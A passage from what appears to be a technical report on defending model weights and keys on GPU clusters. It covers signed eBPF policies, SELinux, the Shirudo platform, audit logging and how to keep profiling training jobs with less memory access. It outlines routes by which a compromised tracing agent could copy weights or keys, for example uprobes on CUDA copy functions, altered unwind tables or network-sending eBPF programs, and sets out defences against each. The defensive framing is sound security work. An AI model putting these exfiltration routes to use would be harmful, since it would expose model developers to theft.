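An LSM program stays attached only while its link exists. The link is a kernel object that represents the attachment, and a process can keep it alive by holding a file descriptor to it or pinning it as a file in the BPF file system. In an ordinary setup, root can remove the policy by deleting that file and ending any process that still holds the link. Root could also leave the policy running and add another key to its list.

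The policy can prevent this by using further hooks to block attempts to delete the file, unmount the file system or access the policy's maps. Freezing the key list's map after filling it is a simpler way to stop user space from changing the list. The logging program also needs protection, since root could otherwise stop it.

The policy should start from the initrd, before ordinary services, because it checks only new requests and does not stop eBPF programs that are already loaded or perf events that are already open. Operators also need to test the policy in log-only mode, because a faulty version could block its own replacement until the machine is rebooted.

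BPF LSM cannot protect itself against other code running in the kernel. A malicious kernel module could remove the policy or change what it returns, so the operator also needs lockdown's integrity mode to block unsigned modules.

Root can also reboot the node with "bpf" missing from the lsm= parameter, or with an initrd that never loads the policy. A signed unified kernel image prevents both changes if Secure Boot is on. As a second barrier, the key-management service can require the TPM to prove which kernel and startup files the node booted with, and withhold the decryption key if they are not the expected ones.

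### SELinux and IPE

SELinux assigns each process to a domain and limits what each domain may do. Its bpf class has separate permissions for creating, reading and writing maps and for loading and running programs. Google's 2019 change added the perf_event class, which covers opening events, accessing whole-machine, kernel and tracepoint data, and reading or changing an open event. Google wanted this for Android because the perf_event_paranoid sysctl applies one setting to the whole machine. With SELinux, Android could set the sysctl to −1, deny perf by default and allow it only for chosen domains.

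SELinux also checks which process reads a perf event after it is open. If a profiler passes its event to another process, SELinux compares that process's domain with the domain that opened the event. The three-rule BPF policy checks only the opening, so it would miss a read by the second process.

SELinux is much less precise for eBPF programs. Its permission to load a program does not distinguish a packet filter from a program that reads memory, or a signed program from an unsigned one. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar distributions, an administrator's login also normally runs in a domain with few restrictions, so the operator would have to tighten the default policy to limit root. An operator who already uses SELinux can keep it to choose which services may trace, and add a BPF LSM policy to require signatures.

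IPE (Integrity Policy Enforcement) is an LSM that allows or blocks code based on where it came from, such as a disk whose contents the kernel has verified. According to the August 2026 kernel documentation, IPE did not yet use eBPF signature verdicts. *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (Singh, 2026) had proposed in May that it do so. Under the proposed patches, an IPE rule could test whether a BPF program's signature was valid, which keyring verified it and whether the program was loaded from inside the kernel.

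IPE support would suit operators who don't want to write and maintain their own security code, and it would leave no link for root to detach. However, it would cover only eBPF loads, so operators would still need other rules for perf and tracefs.

### Shirudo, a gate on every bpf call

Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo, an open-source Linux security platform, on 23 November 2026. Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* describes it as a rewrite of Tetragon that protects running systems while their operators prepare patches. AI agents write small programs that detect or block exploitation of a particular vulnerability. An operator signs each program, and the nodes download it.

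Early in boot, Shirudo starts a BPF LSM program that checks every bpf system call, including those made by root. After that, user space can load only loaders signed by a key in the sealed BPF keyring (Bisi, 2026).

Fastabend and colleagues explain that Shirudo protects its own parts by labeling its executable, its stored files and its active links with extended attributes, which are named values attached to a file. Only a program with the label can use an object that has it, and other programs cannot add or change the label. The label belongs to the object itself, so root cannot get around the rule with a symbolic link or a second file name.

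Shirudo also records each start, load and unload in the node's TPM. If R is the current value of a TPM register, m is a hash describing the new event and H is a hash function, the TPM replaces R with

H(R ‖ m).

Software can add events to this chain, but it cannot remove one or set the register to a value of its choice. Shirudo also logs the events, so an auditor can recalculate the final value on another machine and compare it with the TPM's. If the chain does not match before an operation, Shirudo refuses the operation and treats the node as tainted.

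Shirudo has no permanently running daemon, as Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) notes. This is an advantage over most tracing agents because an attacker has no long-lived privileged process to take over.

An operator needs a TPM 2.0 chip and a kernel with Shirudo's own patches to use Shirudo in production (Zorz, *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*, 2026). On an AI cluster, the operator would also have to keep the GPU and network drivers working with that kernel. The code repository labels the software as pre-release, according to Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026).

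Fastabend and colleagues had AI models write detectors for 489 serious vulnerabilities from June to September 2026. Of the detectors, 317 (65%) loaded and passed the team's tests. The most common failure was a missing kernel module, with 89 cases, and the verifier rejected another 34 detectors. Blocking an attack proved harder than detecting it. The team's 30 verified mitigations often had to block more than the vulnerable operation, and a person needed to judge the side effects.

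In a separate test, OpenAI's Codex wrote a program to block Java4Shell, a vulnerability in Java. The program added an input check to a running Elasticsearch server and stopped an exploit attempt without a restart.

These results concern exploits, so Shirudo's protection against memory reads is inferred from its design. Its gate on bpf calls should stop root or a compromised agent from loading an unsigned program that copies keys. The gate does not cover tracefs probes or perf samples, but an operator could add rules for them in another signed program.

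User space currently attaches a signed program after the loader has loaded it. Fastabend and colleagues want the loader to attach it instead, so that the signature would also cover the attachment point.

A recent kernel feature lets eBPF programs send data over the network directly. Shirudo's developers want it for status reports and alerts, but a malicious program could use it to send a key off the node without help from user space. Whoever signs eBPF programs should therefore check for network calls as well as memory reads. Limits on outgoing connections should be enforced outside the node, where the node's kernel cannot bypass them.

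### Logging loads and listing programs

When auditing is on, Linux's audit system records every eBPF program load and unload. Each record contains the program's ID and the operation, but not the program's type or signer. An accompanying system-call record can identify the process and user. The BPF LSM policy can log the type and signer, and an operator can match its log to the audit log by program ID if the policy also records programs at the bpf_prog hook.

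On a running node, an auditor with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can use bpftool to list the loaded programs, including each program's ID, name, type, load time, maps and the user who loaded it. Other bpftool commands show where programs are attached and print their instructions, including calls to helper functions.

The name is poor evidence, because whoever loads a program can choose it. The list also includes a tag, a short hash of the program's instructions. An operator can record the expected tags for each approved agent on each kernel version, then examine only the programs with unknown tags. The tag does not cover the contents of maps, so it stays the same if someone gives a profiler a different address.

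To find which processes hold each program, bpftool loads a small eBPF program of its own. If that program is unsigned, the signing policy blocks it, and the list appears without the process names.

A program that copied a key and unloaded a second later will not be on the list, although the audit log will show both the load and the unload. The list also comes from the node's own kernel, and some eBPF rootkits can change what tools on the node receive. An auditor should therefore compare the list with records already sent off the node. If those records show that a program loaded and never unloaded, but bpftool does not list it, someone has probably tampered with the node.

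## Profiling training jobs under these restrictions

The controls described so far can block nearly every tracing tool on a node, including those engineers use to find out why a training job has slowed down or stopped. On a cluster with thousands of GPUs, an undiagnosed fault is expensive. However, most of this diagnosis needs only timings and code addresses, which an operator can collect without giving any tool general access to process memory.

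### Why operators trace training jobs

A large training job divides its work among many GPUs, each controlled by its own process on a CPU. The job proceeds in steps, and within each step the GPUs exchange results through collective operations, which finish only when every GPU in the group has joined. One slow GPU therefore holds up the rest. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SysOM-AI*, give the example of a job with 1,000 GPUs and steps of 100 milliseconds. If one GPU is 0.3 milliseconds late in each step, the job wastes

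0.003 × 1,000 × 24 = 72 GPU-hours per day.

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had all run at the same speed. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

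The causes of slow training jobs range from overheating GPUs and faulty network links to late data loading and pauses while Python frees memory. In Lin and colleagues' sample, faulty machines were the main cause in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, and uneven division of the work was much more common.

A job can also hang, meaning it stops making progress without reporting an error. In the *CCL-D* (2026) tests, the monitoring system treated an operation as hung after five minutes. A job with 10,000 GPUs would lose 833 GPU-hours in that time, before anyone began to look for the cause.

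To find the cause of a hang, engineers compare call stacks from different machines. Most healthy machines should show the same stack, so an unusual one points to the fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) warns that the fault may be in a helper process that loads data or writes checkpoints, so the main process's stack is not enough. The system in *Mycroft* (2025) collects these stacks automatically with py-spy, a profiler that reads a Python program's call stack from outside the process.

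### How much memory each method reads

Much of a profiler's work is stack unwinding, and the simplest method uses frame pointers. A frame pointer is a register that holds the address of the current function's part of the stack. That address stores the previous frame pointer, next to the return address, so the kernel can follow the chain from function to function. On a 64-bit machine, these two values take up 16 bytes per function, or 1,024 bytes for a stack of 64 functions. *PEP 831* (Galindo Salgado, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 116 nanoseconds for a stack of that depth.

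Frame pointers are also the best method for confidentiality. The kernel follows the chain itself and returns only code addresses, so the eBPF program doesn't need to call a helper that reads arbitrary memory. Whoever signs the program can easily check that it doesn't call one.

Compilers usually leave frame pointers out to free a register, and a single library without them breaks the chain of stack frames that a profiler follows. Zheng and colleagues found that frame pointers alone correctly identified only about 5% of stack frames in Alibaba's production software. The remedy is to rebuild the software with frame pointers. Meta includes them in all its programs, and Python is built with them by default from version 3.15. Galindo Salgado and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 0.1% to 2.3% for Python across eight machines, although some benchmarks slowed by up to 31%. A training job that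 spends most of its time waiting for GPUs should slow down less.

Without frame pointers, a profiler can use debug information to reconstruct the call stack, because it describes how each function lays out its part of the stack. The perf tool applies this information to copies of the stack, which are 8 KB per sample by default. For the same workload and about 38,000 samples, the saved profile was 306.5 MB, compared with 5.6 MB with frame pointers. Most of the extra data is raw stack memory.

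SysOM-AI, the monitoring system that Zheng and colleagues built at Alibaba, avoids these copies. Its user-space agent converts the debug information into tables and loads them into an eBPF map. The eBPF program uses frame pointers where they work and the tables elsewhere to find each function's return address, which it reads from the stack. This raised accuracy to 70%, and looking up function names on a central server raised it to 95%.

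This method reads about as little as frame pointers do, but the agent controls the tables. An attacker who takes over the agent could change an offset to make the program read something other than a return address. In the published algorithm, the program adds each value to the stack trace before checking whether it is a code address, so one wrong value per sample could be recorded. Four such values would make up a 32-byte key. A signer can prevent this by requiring the program to check each value before recording it, against a list of code regions that the agent cannot alter.

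Profiling Python takes an extra step because an ordinary stack trace mostly shows the interpreter's own functions. To find the Python function names, a profiler follows pointers through the interpreter's data structures. SysOM-AI does this with eBPF. Python 3.15's built-in profiler uses ptrace or process_vm_readv, by default about 10,000 times a second for ten seconds. It typically needs root, CAP_SYS_PTRACE or a relaxed Yama setting, according to its documentation, *profiling.sampling*.

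A change to CPython, the standard Python interpreter, made profiling faster by having the profiler read only the structures it needs instead of whole pages. The profiler still has permission to read all of the target's memory. py-spy can also print each function's local variables, which may include a key. Relaxing Yama is the worst of the three options on a node that holds weights, because it lets any process read the memory of other processes under the same account.

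A job can usually report its own Python stack instead. Python's faulthandler module prints the stack of every thread when the process receives a signal or a time limit expires, even if the Python code is stuck. It fails if the process is stuck inside the kernel. Engineers have to turn it on before the job starts, in the helper processes as well as the main one.

The last method places uprobes on Nvidia's CUDA library, which runs work on GPUs, and its NCCL library, which handles collective operations. Recording when a function starts doesn't require reading memory, but SysOM-AI also reads a few fields from NCCL's internal records to work out which GPUs are communicating. These fields are in different places in different NCCL versions, so the agent needs a list of known positions.

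The same kind of uprobe could copy weights. CUDA's copy functions receive the address of a buffer in CPU memory, and while a model is loading, that buffer holds plaintext weights. Signing the eBPF program does not prevent this, because the signature does not cover which function the program is attached to.

| Method | Process memory read | What the profiler receives | Less intrusive substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
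| Frame pointers | 16 bytes per function | Code addresses | Timings recorded by the job, if they are enough |
| Stack copies | 8 KB per sample by default | Raw stack memory | Frame pointers |
| Debug tables in eBPF | Usually 8 to 16 bytes per function | Code addresses | Frame pointers |
| Python structures | A few fields and names per function | Function names and line numbers | Stacks printed by the job |
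| Uprobes on CUDA and NCCL | None for timings, a few fields to identify a group | Times, sizes and group identifiers | Timings recorded by the job |

Probes on CUDA's CPU-side functions cannot record what happens inside the GPU. *Extending eBPF to GPU Device and Driver Contexts* (Zheng and Yu, 2025) describes this as a limit of many current tools. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *eGPU* by translating eBPF programs into GPU code and inserting them into work already running on the GPU. Their tool records the address, size and time of each memory access. In a small benchmark on one Nvidia P40, it added less delay than an existing tool, but they did not test it on a training job.

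Code inserted this way runs on the GPU, where the weights are, and shares maps with the CPU. In principle, it could copy weights out of GPU memory, which ordinary eBPF programs cannot reach. An operator should keep such tools off any node that holds sensitive weights.

### What profiling has achieved and what it costs

SysOM-AI has run for more than a year on over 80,000 GPUs. In a six-month evaluation, it raised 2,649 alerts, of which 94 were confirmed faults that needed profiling to explain. Zheng and colleagues report that the median time to diagnose a fault fell from days to about ten minutes.

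In one of those cases, a GPU joined each collective operation 0.6 milliseconds late although its own work ran at normal speed. An engineer spent two days on a false lead before the kernel's call stacks showed that network interrupts were running on the same CPU core as the communication thread. The fault was intermittent, so a profiler attached afterwards might have missed it. In another case, a routine system service slowed the kernel's file lookups, and steps on the affected nodes took 60% longer.

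These are good arguments for continuous profiling, but both diagnoses depended on kernel call stacks, which contain no process data. Of the 2,649 alerts, 1,454 (55%) came from matching log messages against known problems, which needs no tracing.

SysOM-AI slowed training by 0.33% at its normal rate of about ten samples a second and by 1.72% at 99 samples a second. Zheng and colleagues measured this on only two GPUs with a small model, and the 0.33% slowdown is no larger than the random variation in their tests. The true slowdown at the normal rate is probably small, but these tests cannot measure it precisely.

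Tencent's system, Argus, relies much more on code inside the job. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of data. The training software marks the start and end of each phase, a library loaded into the process records every GPU operation, and py-spy reads Python stacks from outside. Together they slowed training by less than 2% in tests on 8 and 32 GPUs. Argus has run for over six months on a cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs.

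Only py-spy needs access to another process's memory, and diagnosing the five faults that Zhou and colleagues describe did not depend on it. In one, steps that normally took 4 seconds took more than 200. Timings from inside the job showed that two groups of GPUs were running pure calculations over 150 times slower than the others. In another, the infrastructure monitor indicated that a network port was at fault, but the timings showed that the delay was in calculation. Training recovered as soon as engineers replaced the affected machines.

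Meta's profiling service runs on all of its production machines, most of which do not train models. According to Meta's *Strobelight* (2025), an engineer used the service's data to find one unnecessary copy in an advertising service, and a one-character fix saved the equivalent of about 15,000 servers a year. Meta also feeds records of which branches its programs take back into the compiler, which cuts processor use by up to 20% for some services. Both savings came from data about code and did not require raw process memory.

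The evidence from smaller research systems is weaker. In *eACGM*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) put eBPF probes on CUDA, Python, PyTorch and NCCL, then injected faults into a job on 12 GPUs. They classified 65% to 85% of cases correctly, depending on the fault. But their data had about five normal samples for each abnormal one. If that ratio held in each test, labelling every sample normal would have given the right answer 83% of the time, which is better than all but one of their results. They describe the overhead as low but give no figure.

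### Ways to keep profiling with less access

**In-process profilers.** A profiler inside the job can read only that job's memory and needs no tracing capability. The system in *EROICA* (2025) runs PyTorch's profiler in ordinary restricted containers. Zhou and colleagues found that leaving PyTorch's profiler on all the time made steps 20% to 44% slower and eventually used up the machine's memory, so it suits short sessions. Lighter tools can run for longer. ByteDance's tool records only major operations, in 10% of steps by default, but Lin and colleagues could still identify the main causes of slow jobs from its data.

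An in-process profiler still has to be trustworthy, because any library loaded into the process can read the weights and the key. Argus loads its library through an environment variable, so anyone who can set environment variables for a job could load a malicious library. The operator should build the profiler into the job's signed container image and prevent users from changing that variable.

A signing policy can allow a fixed set of reviewed eBPF profilers and refuse all other eBPF programs. The main drawback is the loss of flexibility. At Meta, an engineer can write a short bpftrace script and run it across the fleet within hours, whereas a new permanent profiler can take several weeks to review and release. Meta calls this freedom "powerfully dangerous", but the safeguards it describes protect performance and data storage, not the confidentiality of process memory. An operator can reduce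 the delay by having reviewers on call to sign short programs during an incident.

SysOM-AI's eBPF program counts in the kernel how often each stack occurs and passes the totals to user space every five seconds. This reduces the data by a factor of 10 to 50 and keeps raw stack memory in the kernel. Aggregation protects secrets only if a signing policy also stops the agent from loading a different eBPF program.

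Less data also makes theft easier to notice. SysOM-AI uploads about 400 TiB a day across the fleet, and a stolen 140 GB model would add only 0.03% to that. Argus reduces its data to 18.7 KB per GPU per step before sending it to its metrics database. For a node with eight GPUs and 15 steps a minute, that is

8 × 15 × 18.7 KB ≈ 2.2 MB per minute.

An operator who sends only these summaries could limit each node's monitoring traffic to 100 KB per second. Copying the model over that connection would then take about 16 days. Argus also saves full traces to central storage, but these would exceed the limit, so they would have to stay on the node until an engineer needs them.

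Engineers can investigate many faults without real weights by removing the faulty node from the job, restarting it with a permissive kernel and running the same software with random weights. The key-management service does not release a key to this node because the TPM reports a different kernel. This method works for most hardware faults, since the speed of a calculation depends mainly on the size of the data. It works less well for faults that are intermittent or appear only when thousands of GPUs run together.

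**Time-limited permission.** An engineer could receive tracing access for half an hour, with a second person's approval. Afterwards, the operator must unload the tracing programs as well as remove the engineer's capabilities. A time limit makes it harder to steal weights but does little to protect a key. The session should therefore start only after the job has erased its keys from memory, and should not overlap with model loading or checkpoint saving.

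### An example with two clusters

Suppose a developer trains a model on a 4,000-GPU cluster and serves it to customers from a second cluster. Each training node holds only part of the model, but an attacker who controls the tracing agent could collect every part. Each serving node holds the complete model and processes requests from the internet. The serving software also changes less often, so its engineers have less need to trace it.

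Both clusters run Linux 7.4 for its BPF keyring. The developer could set the controls as follows.

| Control | Training cluster | Serving cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing agent | One stack profiler, which drops CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON after starting | None |
| unprivileged_bpf_disabled | 1 | 1 |
| perf_event_paranoid | 2 | 2, or the distribution's stricter level |
| Lockdown | Integrity | Confidentiality |
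| Signed eBPF programs | The profiler and the BPF LSM policy | The BPF LSM policy only |
| Perf events | Profiler only, without copies of stacks or registers | Counters only, for one monitoring service |
| Tracefs | No new kprobes or uprobes | Blocked by lockdown |
| ptrace, process_vm_readv and /proc/PID/mem | Refused for processes that handle weights or keys | Refused for processes that handle weights |
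| Decryption key | In the loading process, with a new key for each checkpoint | In the kernel, as a trusted key |
| Startup | Signed kernel image, with a TPM check before the node gets a key | Signed kernel image, with the key tied to it through the TPM |
| Outgoing traffic | Checkpoint storage and limited monitoring data | Replies to customers and limited monitoring data |
| Logs of loads and refusals | Sent to another machine | Sent to another machine |

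The training profiler uses frame pointers, so the developer has to rebuild the main libraries with them. It uses no uprobes. The training software supplies the timings for collective operations, so the agent does not need CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

The next table lists what engineers can still do on nodes that are in use.

| Diagnostic task | Training cluster | Serving cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Find a slow GPU or network link | Yes, from timings in the job | Yes, from timings in the serving software |
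| Identify a stuck collective operation | Yes, from PyTorch's records | Yes, if the serving software keeps such records |
| See the Python stack of a hung process | Yes, if the job can print its own | Yes, if the server can print its own |
| Find slow C++ code | Yes, where libraries have frame pointers | Only with an in-process profiler |
| Find interference from the kernel or another service | Yes, from the profiler's kernel stacks | Mostly lost, apart from counters |
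| Explain why a thread is waiting | Partly, from the job's own timings | Partly, from the server's own timings |
| Collect hardware error reports with rasdaemon | Yes | No, but the server's management hardware may report them |
| Attach py-spy or a debugger | No | No |
| Run a new bpftrace script | Only after review, signing and a restart of the profiler | No |

The training cluster keeps most of its diagnostic ability. The largest gap is in diagnosing unexpected faults that need a new kind of measurement while the job is running. The serving cluster loses more, but engineers can replace a faulty server without stopping the others, then test the removed server with random weights.

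The cost of the lost tools can be estimated roughly. A fault that slows the 4,000-GPU job by 10% wastes 400 GPU-hours every hour. If engineers find it in ten minutes, the loss is 67 GPU-hours, but after two days it is 19,200. Alibaba had 94 faults that needed profiling in six months on about 80,000 GPUs, which is equivalent to about five on 4,000 GPUs. If each of the five took two days to find, the total loss would be

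5 × 19,200 = 96,000 GPU-hours,

or about 0.5% of the cluster's capacity over six months. This is what the developer might lose by giving up profiling of this kind altogether. The proposed settings should cost less, because the signed profiler would still find faults like the network interrupts at Alibaba. The estimate would be too low if faults were often more severe, or if engineers had to stop the whole job to investigate them.

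The risk from a standing channel is harder to estimate because nobody has good figures for how often attackers take over tracing agents. Suppose losing the weights would be as bad for the developer as losing all the computing time from those six months. Unrestricted tracing would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of theft in that period by less than half a percentage point. The threshold is lower if the developer also counts the harm that others could suffer from a stolen model without safeguards.

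If a large job stops under strict settings and the approved tools cannot explain why, engineers will be under pressure to switch the controls off, and a hurried exception could give far more access than a planned one. The developer should therefore set up and practise using the review process, the diagnostic kernel and the test with random weights before the first serious fault.
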